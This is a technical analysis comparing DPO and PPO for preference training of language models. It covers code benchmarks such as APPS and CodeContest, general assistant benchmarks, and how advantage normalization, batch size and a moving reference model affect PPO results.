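The helpfulness result is also the one most affected by how DPO was trained. For Llama 2, the DPO model in the final comparison was trained on a dataset filtered to remove pairs in which both answers were safe or both were unsafe. This made DPO safer, but Xu and colleagues acknowledge in their talk that it also discarded some high-quality data and reduced helpfulness. That makes sense, since a model can still learn from a pair of safe answers which one is more useful. Part of PPO's lead in helpfulness could therefore come from the filter. Using the unfiltered DPO model instead wouldn't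 settle the matter, because that model was less safe.

The scoring models are another reason for caution. They come from the same project as the training data, so they may share some errors with any reward model trained on that data. PPO maximizes such a reward model directly, so it has more opportunity than DPO to benefit from shared errors. Xu and colleagues also collected human judgments for their dialogue experiments, which is the right kind of check on this problem.

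### How the programming pairs were built

Programming datasets usually contain problems, tests and solutions, but no preference labels. Xu and colleagues therefore paired programs that passed the tests with programs that failed. When all five of the model's attempts failed, they used a correct solution from the dataset as the preferred response.

The substitution lets DPO train on problems the model can't solve, which would otherwise produce no pairs, but it also changes what DPO learns. Two programs from the model tend to share a style, so the difference between them is more likely to concern correctness. When a person wrote the preferred program and the model wrote the rejected one, they also differ in variable names, layout, comments and general approach. DPO can then lower its loss by making anything typical of the model's own programs less likely, including the parts that work.

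If each program has probability p of being correct, all five fail with probability (1 − p)⁵.

| Chance that one program is correct | Chance that all five fail |
|---|---|
| 50% | 3% |
| 20% | 33% |
| 10% | 59% |
| 5% | 77% |
| 1% | 95% |

Nearly all the preferred programs therefore come from the model on easy problems and from the dataset on hard ones. After supervised fine-tuning, the 7B model solved 30.0 percent of introductory APPS test problems within five attempts. If the introductory training problems were equally difficult for it, about 70 percent of them would need a solution from the dataset, and the share would be higher at interview and competition level. The true share may have been somewhat lower, because the model had already seen the training problems during fine-tuning.

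This choice doesn't arise with PPO, which learns from the programs it samples and their test results, so a problem it never solves gives it no example of a correct answer. Access to the dataset's solutions should in principle help DPO, but in practice the benefit depends on how well DPO handles responses that the policy would be unlikely to write.

*Aligning CodeLLMs with Direct Preference Optimization* (2024) offers some evidence that DPO can do badly on preference data from another model. In one experiment, DeepSeek-Coder was trained with DPO on pairs generated by CodeQwen1.5 and ended up worse than the instruction-tuned model it had started from. The paper recommends building pairs from the policy's own outputs. In Xu and colleagues' experiment, only the preferred program in each pair came from elsewhere. This might be worse, because a program's source then perfectly predicts its label.

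### APPS

Xu and colleagues counted an APPS problem as solved if at least one of five programs was correct. At 7 billion parameters, PPO solved 29.4 percent of the introductory problems and supervised fine-tuning alone solved 30.0 percent, a difference of six problems in a test set of 1,000. The standard error of that difference is about 2 percentage points if the two models' successes are treated as independent. The two models are therefore effectively tied, and a full PPO run with Xu and colleagues' preferred settings produced no measurable gain on these problems.

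PPO did better at 13 and 34 billion parameters, where it beat both supervised fine-tuning and iterative DPO. This may be because a stronger model generates more correct programs. PPO can only reinforce what it samples, and when every attempt at a problem fails equally, the rewards don't show which came closest. The 7B model may have generated too few correct programs to learn much. Testing this explanation would require the share of training problems that each model solved at least once.

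Xu and colleagues write in their abstract that PPO surpasses "other alignment methods in all cases." The 7B result fits that claim only if supervised fine-tuning doesn't count as an alignment method. Someone deciding whether to run PPO would want to count it, because it takes far less compute.

The published APPS comparison includes iterative DPO but no DPO run on a fixed set of pairs, so it also can't show whether standard DPO works on programming problems. The evidence for a complete failure of standard DPO comes from CodeContest.

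### CodeContest

*Competition-Level Code Generation with AlphaCode* (2022) introduced the CodeContest dataset along with AlphaCode, DeepMind's system for competitive programming. The dataset includes extra tests that cut the share of wrong programs accepted as correct to 4 percent, from between 30 and 60 percent in earlier datasets. With weaker tests, PPO would learn to write incorrect programs that pass them. AlphaCode was limited to 10 submissions per problem, and Xu and colleagues kept that limit. Their models generated 1,000 programs for each problem, and at most 10 of them counted as submissions.

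The test set has 165 problems, according to *Code Generation with AlphaCodium* (2024), so the percentages convert easily into problem counts.

| Method | Solved | Problems out of 165 |
|---|---|---|
| Supervised fine-tuning | 15.2% | 25 |
| DPO | 0.0% | 0 |
| PPO | 22.4% | 37 |

PPO also beat the 41-billion-parameter AlphaCode model, for which Xu and colleagues report 16.4 percent (27 problems) under the same sampling limit. Iterative DPO still scored below PPO.

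PPO solved 12 more problems than supervised fine-tuning. If the two models' successes were independent, that lead of about 7 percentage points would have a standard error of about 4. But both models attempted the same problems, so a problem-by-problem comparison would be more precise. If PPO solved all 25 problems that supervised fine-tuning solved, plus 12 others, chance would be a very unlikely explanation. The evidence would be weaker if PPO failed many of those 25 and solved different ones instead.

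Sampling error is not a concern for DPO's result, because the DPO-trained model solved no problems in up to 1,650 submissions. Before preference training, the model could solve 25 of the same problems, so DPO removed an ability the model already had.

This is possible because the DPO loss depends only on the difference between two log-ratios. The loss can improve even when the probabilities of the preferred and rejected programs both fall, as long as the rejected one falls by a larger factor. The probability they lose goes to other outputs, and the loss doesn't directly control which ones.

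A small example in the talk by Xu and colleagues shows that DPO can favor an answer that is absent from the training data and that the reference model would never produce. A prompt has three possible answers, and the reference model gives the first two a probability of 0.5 each and the third a probability of 0. The training data contains a single comparison, in which the first answer beats the second. The DPO loss is at its minimum whenever the second answer has zero probability and the first doesn't, however the probability is divided between the first and the third. In their example, DPO ended with 0.1 on the first answer and 0.9 on the third.

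PPO handles the same case better because it samples from the policy. If the policy produces the third answer, the KL penalty is infinite because the reference model gives that answer zero probability. A real language model gives almost every text a probability above zero, so the penalty would be large but finite. In DPO, the reference model's probabilities enter the loss only for the two responses in each pair, so the policy can drift toward other outputs without changing the loss.

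The example proves that the DPO loss permits a collapse, but other experiments show that many DPO runs on code don't have one. *Function-Level Execution Feedback for Code Preference Optimization* (2026) used DPO to train models on pairs of a passing and a failing program drawn from the same pool of candidates. The models had pass rates between 14.2 and 84.4 percent across seven reported measures. Training updated a small set of added parameters with a learning rate of 0.0000005, which limits how far the policy can move.

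This means the claim in Xu and colleagues' slides that DPO "usually fails to tackle hard tasks like code generation" is too broad. Their CodeContest run did fail completely, but a single score of 0.0 percent doesn't show whether the cause was the pairs, the optimizer settings or the difficulty of the problems. Testing the model at several points during training would be a sensible check after such a score, because a model that improves before it collapses needs different treatment from one that declines from the first update.

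### Five datasets and eleven benchmarks

Ivison and colleagues studied a more typical use of preference training, improving a general assistant. They started from Tülu 2 13B, a Llama 2 model with supervised fine-tuning on a large, varied set of instructions. For each of five datasets, they trained one model with DPO and one with PPO on the same labelled pairs.

They tested the models on 11 benchmarks in six categories:

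- factuality: MMLU, a multiple-choice exam in many subjects
- reasoning: GSM8K, a set of grade-school math problems, and BIG-Bench Hard, a set of difficult reasoning tasks
- coding: HumanEval+ and MBPP+, which run the model's programs against tests
- truthfulness: TruthfulQA, which asks about common misconceptions
- safety: ToxiGen, which measures toxic output, and XSTest, which includes harmless requests that a model might wrongly refuse
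- instruction following: two versions of AlpacaEval, in which a language model judges the responses, and IFEval, which checks for explicit requirements such as a minimum length

Across the five datasets, PPO's overall score was on average 0.7 points higher than DPO's. PPO gained 2.9 points in coding, 2.3 in safety and 1.3 in reasoning, and lost 2.5 in truthfulness. The overall score is the plain mean of six categories, so the other two, factuality and instruction following, must together have contributed very little. Because the categories are weighted equally, TruthfulQA, the only truthfulness benchmark, counts as much as the three instruction-following benchmarks combined.

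Training on UltraFeedback, a dataset of responses from various models, labeled by GPT-4, gave the best results. The table shows these scores and those from a later test that used Llama 3 8B as the base model.

| | Tülu 2 13B, SFT | DPO | PPO | Llama 3 8B, SFT | DPO | PPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Factuality | 55.4 | 55.3 | 56.0 | 58.0 | 59.4 | 59.5 |
| Reasoning | 47.8 | 50.9 | 52.0 | 58.6 | 56.2 | 57.0 |
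| Coding | 45.1 | 45.9 | 47.7 | 56.4 | 55.6 | 55.9 |
| Truthfulness | 56.6 | 69.3 | 71.5 | 59.2 | 71.4 | 69.6 |
| Safety | 91.8 | 91.9 | 91.8 | 92.8 | 91.7 | 91.4 |
| Instruction following | 44.2 | 52.8 | 54.4 | 42.6 | 50.4 | 56.0 |
| Average | 56.8 | 61.0 | 62.2 | 61.3 | 64.1 | 64.9 |

With Tülu 2, PPO led by 1.2 points. Since its average lead over all five datasets was 0.7, its average lead on the other four must have been about 0.6. The results by category also varied between datasets. Averaged over all five, PPO made models safer but less truthful than DPO did. On UltraFeedback, however, which produced the best models, PPO led by 2.2 points in truthfulness and matched DPO in safety. On the other four datasets, PPO must therefore have trailed by an average of nearly 4 points in truthfulness and led by nearly 3 in safety.

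Both methods improved on supervised fine-tuning by much more than they differed from each other. DPO raised the Tülu 2 average by 4.2 points and PPO by 5.4, so DPO achieved nearly four fifths of PPO's improvement.

Switching to better preference data helped more than switching from DPO to PPO. In the sequence that Nathan Lambert, one of the authors, describes in Interconnects' *RLHF roundup*, training with DPO on the HH data added 1.3 points to the supervised model, switching from HH to UltraFeedback added another 2.9, and switching from DPO to PPO added the final 1.2.

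A lead of about one point is also close to the variation between reported scores for the same setup. Ivison and colleagues report an average of 62.2 for one PPO configuration in their main results and 61.7 for the same configuration in an appendix. With the lower figure, PPO's lead on UltraFeedback would shrink from 1.2 to 0.7 points. PPO was ahead on average across five datasets, so its lead isn't necessarily an accident, but the result of any one pair of runs could easily change by half a point.

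### The Llama 3 runs

Ivison and colleagues write that their Llama 3 runs showed the same trends as their other experiments, including "DPO performing better than PPO." But their table shows PPO ahead, 64.9 to 64.1, as it was in their other experiments. The category scores in the table also average to its totals. They most likely swapped the two names in the sentence, and the table is the better guide.

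However, the table gives weaker support for PPO than its average suggests. PPO led DPO by 5.6 points in instruction following but trailed it by about 0.2 points on average across the other five categories. With Tülu 2, by contrast, PPO was still 1.1 points ahead after excluding instruction following.

The size of PPO's lead over DPO with Llama 3 depends heavily on how the benchmarks are weighted. If each category score is the plain mean of its benchmarks, weighting all 11 benchmarks equally would raise the lead from 0.8 to about 1.5 points, because instruction following would then count three times as much as truthfulness. Dropping instruction following would give DPO a tiny lead. With Tülu 2, PPO's lead stays at 1.2 points under equal weighting.

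Two of the three instruction-following benchmarks are versions of AlpacaEval, which the authors had reservations about. Interconnects describes the PPO models as "extremely yappy and a little unhinged" despite their high AlpacaEval scores, and warns against trusting those scores blindly. The same article says PPO had been less successful with base models other than Llama 2. The Llama 3 runs reused the hyperparameters from the earlier experiments for both methods, so they show how well those settings transfer. Tuning on Llama 3 might have helped either method.

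PPO's best Llama 3 model, trained with a larger reward model, averaged 65.8, the highest in the study. The authors had no firm explanation for PPO's advantage. In *Fine-tuning a “good” model with PPO*, a talk about the project, Lambert (2024) listed among the takeaways, "PPO gets the best model, but we don't know why."

### A collapse on code and a small edge in general use

DPO trailed PPO by 22.4 percentage points on CodeContest and by about one point on the general benchmarks. The two gaps are on different scales and have different causes. On CodeContest, DPO fell from the supervised starting model's 15.2 percent to zero, which accounts for about two thirds of the gap, and PPO's improvement over that model accounts for the rest. On the general benchmarks, DPO raised the supervised model's average by several points, and PPO raised it slightly more.

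With Tülu 2, DPO training on UltraFeedback raised the coding score from 45.1 to 45.9. With Llama 3, it lowered the score from 56.4 to 55.6, and PPO lowered it almost as much. Neither change resembles the collapse in programming ability on CodeContest, so that collapse can't be a general effect of the DPO loss on a model that writes code. It has to do with that particular run, whose training data consisted of difficult programming problems.

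Ivison and colleagues also found a smaller gap than some practitioners expected. According to Interconnects, people in industry had said privately that PPO could beat DPO by "well more than 5% on average," though without specifying the benchmarks. A commercial lab might reach a gap of that size with better reward models, more prompts or tests that measure different qualities. On public data with identical labels, PPO's advantage over DPO for a general assistant was about a fifth of the total gain from preference training.

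## Setting advantage normalization, batch size and the reference model

Xu and colleagues credit their PPO results to three settings: normalized advantages, large batches and a reference model that slowly follows the policy. Ivison and colleagues also beat DPO with PPO, but they used only the first of these settings, with small batches and a fixed reference model.

### Advantage normalization

Normalization subtracts the mean advantage of the batch from each token's advantage and divides by the standard deviation:

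Ã_t = (A_t − μ) / (σ + ε),

where ε is a tiny constant that prevents division by zero.

For example, Xu and colleagues gave a program a reward of 10 if it passed all its tests and 0 otherwise. Suppose the policy writes 64 programs and two pass. The mean reward is 20/64, or 0.31, and the standard deviation is 1.74. For simplicity, assume the programs have equal lengths, there is no KL penalty, and the value model predicts the same number for every token. With γ and λ both set to 1, as in Xu and colleagues' runs, a token's advantage is its program's reward minus that prediction.

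| | Two passing programs | 62 failing programs |
|---|---|---|
| Advantage if the value model predicts 0 | 10 | 0 |
| Advantage if it predicts 3 | 7 | −3 |
| Advantage if it predicts −2 | 12 | 2 |
| Normalized advantage in all three cases | 5.57 | −0.18 |

When the value model predicts −2, every failing program has a positive advantage, so the update pushes its probability up. A constant error like this has no effect when averaged over enough samples, because a policy can't make all its responses more likely at once. Normalization removes the error, which would otherwise add a lot of noise in a batch of 64.

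Errors of this kind are realistic early in training. Huang and colleagues initialize their value model as a copy of the reward model, whose outputs before the final token are almost always negative. In one of their examples, the reward model outputs −4.87 at the first token and 0.65 at the last. If a value model started with those outputs and λ were 1, the first token would have an advantage of about 5.5. Bad responses would often have positive advantages too.

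Dividing by the standard deviation makes the result independent of the reward's units, so a reward of 1 for a correct program would give the same 5.57. The division probably matters less than subtracting the mean. Wei, Pu and colleagues (2026) point out in *To Critic Or Not To Critic* that common optimizers such as AdamW already make updates largely insensitive to the size of the gradient.

The textbook *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) warns that normalization changes the exact direction of the gradient. But *SeeUPO* (2026) argues that normalizing over a whole batch leaves the optimal policy unchanged, because every sample gets the same shift and divisor.

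Normalization can also hurt training when a batch contains no successes. Suppose all 64 programs fail, and the value model predicts 0.1 for half of them and 0.3 for the other half. The advantages are −0.1 and −0.3, which normalize to +1 and −1. The policy then learns to favor the failing programs that the value model rated lower, even though the test results were the same for all 64. This is one reason to use normalization with batches large enough to contain some successes.

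Logging the mean and standard deviation of the raw advantages is one way to check whether a run needs normalization. A mean far from zero indicates that the value model is systematically wrong, and a standard deviation that jumps between batches means some batches count for much more than others. In Xu and colleagues' APPS experiment, PPO without normalization solved only 18.0 percent of introductory problems, compared with 38.6 percent for the supervised model.

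### Batch size

A batch gradient averages the gradients of B responses. If the responses are independent and each response's gradient has variance V, the average has variance V/B. Going from 64 responses to 512 therefore reduces the typical size of the noise by a factor of √8, or about 2.8.

Wei and colleagues turn this into an estimate of how closely a batch gradient points in the right direction. They approximate its expected cosine similarity to the true gradient as

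c / √(1 + ν/B),

where ν is the noise variance divided by the squared length of the average gradient, and c is the similarity that an infinitely large batch would reach. With no bias (c = 1) and ν = 512, the similarity is 0.33 for a batch of 64, 0.71 for 512 and 0.94 for 4,096. Larger batches help less and less, and they can't correct a bias that the value model introduces.

Small batches are a bigger problem when the reward is usually zero. If each program passes with probability p, a batch of B programs contains no success with probability (1 − p)^B. At a 1 percent success rate, 53 percent of batches of 64 contain no success, compared with 0.6 percent of batches of 512. At a 5 percent success rate, only 4 percent of batches of 64 contain no success.

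The 1 percent case is close to Xu and colleagues' situation on CodeContest. Before PPO, their model solved 0.9 percent of problems within ten attempts, so its success rate on a single attempt must have been between 0.09 and 0.9 percent. If the training problems were about as hard, between 56 and 94 percent of batches of 64 would have contained no correct program at the start of PPO. The share was probably lower, because the model had already trained on those problems.

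In dialogue, by contrast, a reward model gives almost every response a different score, so even a small batch contains better and worse responses for PPO to learn from.

Signs of a batch that is too small include a reward curve that jumps around between updates and, with pass/fail rewards, many batches without a success. The gradient norm is another check. If noise dominates, doubling the batch should multiply the norm by about 0.71. In Li, Wang and colleagues (2026), *When Do Larger Batches Help Scale LLM Reinforcement Learning?*, the norm fell at nearly this rate as batches grew from 64 to 1,024 prompts, with eight responses to each. Going from 2,048 to 4,096 prompts multiplied it by only 0.82, which suggests that noise no longer dominated.

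### A reference model that follows the policy

In Xu and colleagues' third setting, the reference model's weights are an exponential moving average of the policy's weights. They credit the technique to OpenAI's InstructGPT paper but give neither a formula nor a decay rate. The usual formula is

θ_ref ← τ θ_ref + (1 − τ) θ,

where θ is the policy's weights and τ is slightly below 1. With τ = 0.99, the reference model stays about 100 updates behind a policy that moves at a steady speed.

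The reference model is moved because a fixed one can hold the policy too close to its starting point. Xu and colleagues used a β of 0.1. Suppose a correct program has 500 tokens, and the policy's log-probability per token averages 0.2 higher than the reference model's. The KL penalty is then 0.1 × 500 × 0.2 = 10, which cancels the whole reward for passing the tests. This problem is more likely with code, because programs in these experiments could be up to 1,024 tokens long, compared with 256 for dialogue responses.

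If β is too high, the total penalty grows until it offsets further gains in reward, and the reward levels off. Lowering β is the simpler remedy. Moving the reference model also loosens the penalty, but gradually. In the first section's example with three responses, training to the optimum at β = 2, resetting the reference model to that policy and training again gives exactly the optimum for β = 1. After four rounds, the policy reaches the optimum for β = 0.5, and its KL from the original model has grown from 0.061 to 0.722.

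If PPO's reference model is updated during training, the KL penalty limits how fast the policy changes but no longer limits how far it can move from the SFT model. PPO is then less constrained than DPO with a fixed reference model, even if both use the same β. A comparison of the two should therefore report each policy's KL from a frozen copy of the SFT model.

The value of β can matter much more than whether the reference model is updated. Xu and colleagues tried four values and measured the OpenAssistant reward for dialogue and the average share of APPS problems that a 13-billion-parameter model solved within five attempts.

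| β | PPO, dialogue | PPO, APPS | DPO, dialogue | DPO, APPS |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.705 | 13.0% | Not applicable | Not applicable |
| 0.05 | 0.720 | 14.1% | 0.609 | 12.56% |
| 0.1 | 0.718 | 15.1% | 0.611 | 12.0% |
| 0.2 | 0.629 | 14.9% | 0.597 | 12.32% |

PPO's dialogue score at β = 0.1 is the same as in the full setup, so these runs presumably used a moving reference model. Doubling β to 0.2 lowered the dialogue score by 0.089 and erased most of PPO's lead over DPO. On APPS, removing the KL penalty lowered PPO's score from 15.1 to 13.0 percent.

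### What each setting added

Xu and colleagues started with a basic PPO setup and a batch size of 64, then added the three settings one after another. The programming runs used a 34-billion-parameter model. The table shows the share of APPS problems solved within five attempts at each difficulty level, and the share of CodeContest problems solved within 10, 100 and 1,000 attempts.

| | SFT model | Basic PPO | + advantage normalization | + large batch | + moving reference model |
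|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| HH dialogue reward | 0.532 | 0.706 | 0.716 | 0.716 | 0.718 |
| APPS introductory | 38.6% | 18.0% | 38.1% | 42.3% | 44.4% |
| APPS interview | 10.1% | 2.4% | 11.4% | 14.6% | 18.0% |
| APPS competition | 3.9% | 1.1% | 4.6% | 7.5% | 9.1% |
| CodeContest, 10 attempts | 0.9% | 4.3% | 6.8% | 5.1% | 6.8% |
| CodeContest, 100 attempts | 4.3% | 6.0% | 9.4% | 12.8% | 13.7% |
| CodeContest, 1,000 attempts | 12.0% | 7.7% | 15.4% | 19.6% | 21.4% |

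Xu and colleagues write that "the most significant benefit is brought by using a large batch size." Their table doesn't support this if "benefit" means the improvement as each technique is added. Advantage normalization added more than the large batch in six of the seven rows and the same amount in the other. On introductory APPS problems, advantage normalization added 20.1 points, the large batch added 4.2, and the moving reference model added 2.1.

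The statement makes more sense if the benefit means the improvement over supervised fine-tuning (SFT). On introductory problems, normalization only brought PPO back to about the level of the SFT model, and the large batch took it clearly above that level. The large batch also helped proportionally more on harder problems, raising the share solved by 11 percent at introductory level, 28 percent at interview level and 63 percent at competition level. One would expect this pattern if small batches often contain too few successes.

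On dialogue, the three settings made little difference. PPO scored 0.706 without any of them, above DPO's 0.611 and iterative DPO's 0.678, and using all three added only 0.012. So they can't explain why PPO beat DPO on this task.

On APPS, these settings determine whether DPO or PPO scores higher. With the same 34-billion-parameter model, iterative DPO solved 34.2 percent of introductory problems, 16 points more than basic PPO but 4 points fewer than PPO with advantage normalization. Someone who ran PPO without normalizing the advantages would have concluded that DPO was better for code.

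On CodeContest, basic PPO solved more problems than the SFT model within 10 attempts but fewer within 1,000, so whether it improved on the SFT model depends on the number of attempts allowed. The policy probably got better at some problems but lost the variety that lets a model solve others after many attempts.

These CodeContest scores almost certainly come from the validation set. The full PPO setup solved 21.4 percent of problems here, counting a problem as solved if any of 1,000 programs was correct. It solved 22.4 percent of the test set with at most 10 submissions chosen from 1,000 programs. The second score could not be higher if both came from the same problems and programs. The percentages here also fit a set of 117 problems, not the test set's 165. With 117 problems, normalization raised the number solved by nine, the large batch by five and the moving reference model by two. Xu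 and colleagues also used validation scores to choose which checkpoint to keep, which can inflate all of these results.

The smaller APPS gains are uncertain too. On introductory problems, where the standard error is 2 percentage points, the moving reference model adds about 2 points and the large batch adds about 4. The moving reference model's 3.4-point gain on interview-level problems is more convincing, because the test set has 3,000 of them. But Xu and colleagues report only one score per setup, so it isn't clear how much the results would change with another random seed.

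### Why the order matters

Xu and colleagues added the settings one after another, so they measured each one only in combination with those already added. They tested normalization with a batch size of 64, and the large batch only with normalization on.

Suppose the missing run would have scored 38 percent on introductory APPS problems. Adding the large batch first would then have raised the score by 20 points, and adding normalization next would have raised it by about 4. PPO's first and last scores would be the same, but the large batch would appear to matter most, instead of normalization.

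Advantage normalization and batch size probably interact. Normalization and larger batches both reduce the noise from a badly calibrated value model. A larger batch also gives better estimates of the mean and standard deviation used for normalization, which *Deep Reinforcement Learning* notes can be noisy in small batches. In a batch of 64, a correct program has a normalized advantage of 7.9 if it is the only success, but 3.9 if it is one of four.

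Testing every combination of three settings takes eight runs. Removing one setting at a time from the full setup takes only three runs beyond the full setup itself. This shows what each setting contributes to the setup someone would actually use, though the contributions won't necessarily add up to the total gain.

Xu and colleagues also varied batch size on its own, using a 13-billion-parameter model on APPS, and scores rose with batch size at every level of difficulty. They write that a batch size of 64 could harm the SFT model, "resulting in a 33.7% performance level" on introductory problems. But their main results give the same 33.7 percent for the 13-billion-parameter SFT model without PPO. Either PPO with a batch size of 64 left the score unchanged, or they quoted the wrong number.

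### Why a batch of 64 worked for Ivison and colleagues

Ivison and colleagues beat DPO using PPO with a batch of 64, normalized advantages and a fixed reference model. They also tried larger batches, mainly to speed up training, since generating responses took most of the time. Raising the rollout batch from 64 to 512 cut training from 60 hours to 12, but the average score fell from 61.7 to 61.1.

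Ivison and colleagues changed something different from what Xu and colleagues changed, so this result doesn't necessarily contradict theirs. The rollout batch is the number of responses the policy generates before training on them. The gradient batch is the number used for one update. Ivison and colleagues increased the rollout batch but kept the gradient batch at 64, so each update was as noisy as before. They kept the gradient batch small because of memory limits and because training needed about 900 updates to converge. A gradient batch of 512 would have allowed only about 119 updates in one pass through their 60,908 prompts.

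Xu and colleagues split their 512 responses into four gradient batches of 128, but they don't say how they split the batch of 64 in the basic setup. If they also split that batch into four, each update in the basic setup used only 16 responses, and the larger batch reduced the noise in every update without adding updates per rollout batch.

Ivison and colleagues also tried generating several responses to each prompt, which increased both kinds of batch.

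| Rollout batch | Gradient batch | Updates per rollout batch | Training time | Average score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 64 | 64 | 1 | 60 hours | 61.7 |
| 512 | 64 | 8 | 12 hours | 61.1 |
| 1,024 | 128 | 8 | 16 hours | 61.1 |
| 1,024 | 256 | 4 | 32 hours | 61.4 |

The score fell as the number of updates per rollout batch rose, from 61.7 with one update to 61.4 with four and 61.1 with eight. With eight updates, the score was the same for gradient batches of 64 and 128. A likely reason for the decline is that the policy changes with every update, so by the eighth it is training on responses from a version of itself that is seven updates old.

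These differences are small, and Ivison and colleagues' two published scores for the default setup, 61.7 and 62.2, differ by almost as much. But *Magistral* (2025), Mistral's report on its first reasoning model, describes a similar pattern. In tests with a 3-billion-parameter model and GRPO, a PPO variant without a value model, batch size made little difference when each batch was used for a single update. Performance fell when a batch was split into more than two parts for separate updates. As in Ivison and colleagues' results, splitting a large batch this way was worse than using a rollout batch the size of one part.

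Stale samples caused a more serious problem in Ivison and colleagues' early attempts. Like most PPO implementations, theirs computed the old log-probabilities and value predictions once for the whole rollout batch. With the larger batch, training became very unstable because the value model didn't learn fast enough to provide reliable advantages. They fixed this by recomputing the log-probabilities and value predictions with the latest models before each update.

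Their default setup avoids the problem by making only one update per rollout batch. PPO's clipping then does nothing, because the policy being updated is still the one that generated the responses, so the ratio ρ_t is 1 for every token. Their results therefore show that on-policy training with a value model can beat DPO, but not that PPO's clipped objective is needed to do so.

### Other differences between the PPO setups

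Several other settings may explain why Ivison and colleagues could use smaller batches. Huang and colleagues, whose settings are also in the table, used large gradient batches when they reproduced OpenAI's summarization work.

| | Xu and colleagues | Ivison and colleagues | Huang and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rollout batch | 512 | 64 | 512 |
| Gradient batch | 128 | 64 | 512 |
| Passes over each batch | Not stated | 1 | 4 |
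| Policy learning rate | 0.00001 | 0.000001 | 0.000003 |
| λ | 1 | 0.95 | 0.95 |
| β | 0.1 | 0.05, or 0.0325 with larger reward models | 0.05 |
| Reference model | Moving average | Fixed | Fixed |
| Value model starts from | Not stated | Reward model | Reward model |
| Sampling temperature | 1.0 | 0.7 | 0.7 |

The learning rate is the most obvious candidate. Xu and colleagues use a rate ten times that of Ivison and colleagues. Li and colleagues find that with the Adam optimizer, the learning rate should scale with the square root of the batch size. By this rule, a rate of 0.00001 for a batch of 512 corresponds to about 0.0000035 for a batch of 64. Xu and colleagues list only one policy learning rate. If they used it for both batch sizes, the small-batch runs may have performed badly partly because the rate was too high. Lowering it might then have recovered some of the gain they attribute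 to the larger batch.

The choice of λ also affects how noisy the advantage is. With λ = 1, the advantage uses the actual reward at the end of the response, so it includes all the randomness in the later tokens. With λ = 0.95, a prediction error 20 tokens later gets only about 36 percent of the weight of the current one, so the advantage depends more on the value model's nearby predictions. This reduces noise but adds bias if the value model is wrong. Ivison and colleagues could therefore use smaller batches but needed a good value model, which fits the instability they saw when its predictions were out of date.

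Starting the value model from the reward model helps with this, because the reward model has already learned to judge responses. Huang and colleagues say that this can greatly improve the first policy updates, and they found that the trained value model works like a reward model that scores every token. Xu and colleagues couldn't do this directly for programming, where they used test results instead of a reward model. If their value model had to learn from scratch, its early predictions would have been poor, which could explain why normalization helped so much more with code than with dialogue. They also normalized the value model's targets, but they didn't test this setting separately.

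Ivison and colleagues found that making more than one pass over each batch destabilized training. Going through the whole prompt dataset more than once didn't help and sometimes caused a complete collapse. Huang and colleagues successfully made four passes over each batch, but their gradient batches were eight times as large.

Two smaller details, dropout and reward normalization, can also spoil a PPO run. Dropout randomly disables parts of a network during training, so the same token's log-probability changes from one calculation to the next. The ratio ρ_t would then differ from 1 before the policy had changed, so Huang and colleagues turn dropout off. They also tested normalizing rewards in addition to advantages, which led to shorter summaries that the judge preferred less often.

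### Earlier and later evidence on normalization

Advantage normalization was common long before the DPO comparisons. Huang and colleagues trace it to work on simulated control tasks, including Engstrom and colleagues' *Implementation Matters in Deep RL* (2020) and a large study of design choices by Andrychowicz and colleagues (2021). Engstrom and colleagues found that implementation details accounted for much of PPO's lead over an older algorithm, TRPO. The dispute over DPO is closely parallel, since similar details affect which method appears better.

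By 2024, advantage normalization was also standard for language models. Ivison and colleagues compared their code with four other open-source PPO implementations, and all five used it. Xu and colleagues' basic setup was therefore unusually weak, and the 20 points normalization added on APPS matter mostly to someone whose code leaves it out.

Recent studies find much smaller effects. *Magistral* reports no significant difference between normalizing advantages over a gradient batch, normalizing them over the responses to one prompt, and not normalizing them. *The Art of Scaling Reinforcement Learning Compute for LLMs* (2025) compares similar options and adopts normalization over the whole batch because it is "marginally better."

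These results contradict Xu and colleagues less than they appear to. Both studies behind these results train without a value model and subtract the average reward for the same prompt, even in the version they describe as having no normalization, so they test only whether to divide by a standard deviation. Xu and colleagues' basic setup did not correct a value model that was wrong on average, so much of the improvement they measured may come from subtracting the mean.

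Dividing by the standard deviation can even be harmful when the standard deviation is calculated separately for each prompt. *Prompt-Level Reward Specifications for Open-Ended Post-Training* (2026) compares three responses with rewards of 0, 0.5 and 1 to three others with rewards of 0.45, 0.5 and 0.55. Both sets have the same normalized advantages, although the differences in the second set are ten times smaller and may be mostly noise. In the paper's experiment, subtracting the mean without dividing led to faster improvement and higher rewards. *CUA-Gym* (2026), which trains agents to use computers, omits the division for the same reason.

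Liu, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Part I*, tested when dividing by the standard deviation of the rewards matters. They trained Qwen3 models with 4 and 8 billion parameters on easy and hard math problems. On easy problems, nearly all the responses soon had the same reward, so the standard deviation became very small and dividing by it made the updates too large. Removing the division made training more stable on these problems but made little difference on hard ones, where the rewards remained varied. The most reliable method was to subtract each prompt's mean reward and divide by the standard deviation of the whole batch.

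Subtracting only the mean of the whole batch can fail without a value model. In a document-retrieval task, *Harnessing the Power of Reinforcement Learning for Language-Model-Based Information Retriever* (2025) found that this normalization made the advantages depend mainly on how difficult each query was, and the model learned almost nothing. A response to an easy query looks good next to responses to hard ones, even if it is poor for that query. PPO's value model is supposed to prevent this by predicting the reward for each prompt separately, so normalizing over the batch is a safer default for PPO than for methods without a value model.

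### Recent evidence on batch size

Larger batches help much more on some tasks than on others. *Scaling Reinforcement Learning for Content Moderation with Large Language Models* (2025) reports that increasing the batch from 128 to 1,024 raised the share of violations found, at 90 percent precision, from 18 to 81 percent. *Demystifying Design Choices of Reinforcement Fine-tuning* (2026) reports only small gains on math problems from increasing the batch from 32 to 128. On one dataset, a model that had not improved with a simple setup went from 21 to 22 percent on test problems.

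Part of this variation may come from how researchers adjust the learning rate. Li and colleagues compared batch sizes after the same number of training responses. When they raised the learning rate with the square root of the batch size, models learned about equally fast with batches of 64 to 1,024 prompts. When they doubled the batch from 128 to 256 prompts without changing the rate, training needed 67 percent more responses to reach the same score. A comparison that changes only the batch size can therefore favor whichever size suits the learning rate.

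Wei and colleagues provide the best evidence on how batch size and the value model interact. They compared PPO with GRPO at different batch sizes in more than 1,200 training runs, 96 of them with language models. PPO generally did better with small batches. On math problems, GRPO caught up at batch sizes between 256 and 1,024 responses, depending on how much PPO relied on its value model. On longer terminal tasks, GRPO needed about 2,048 responses per batch to catch up.

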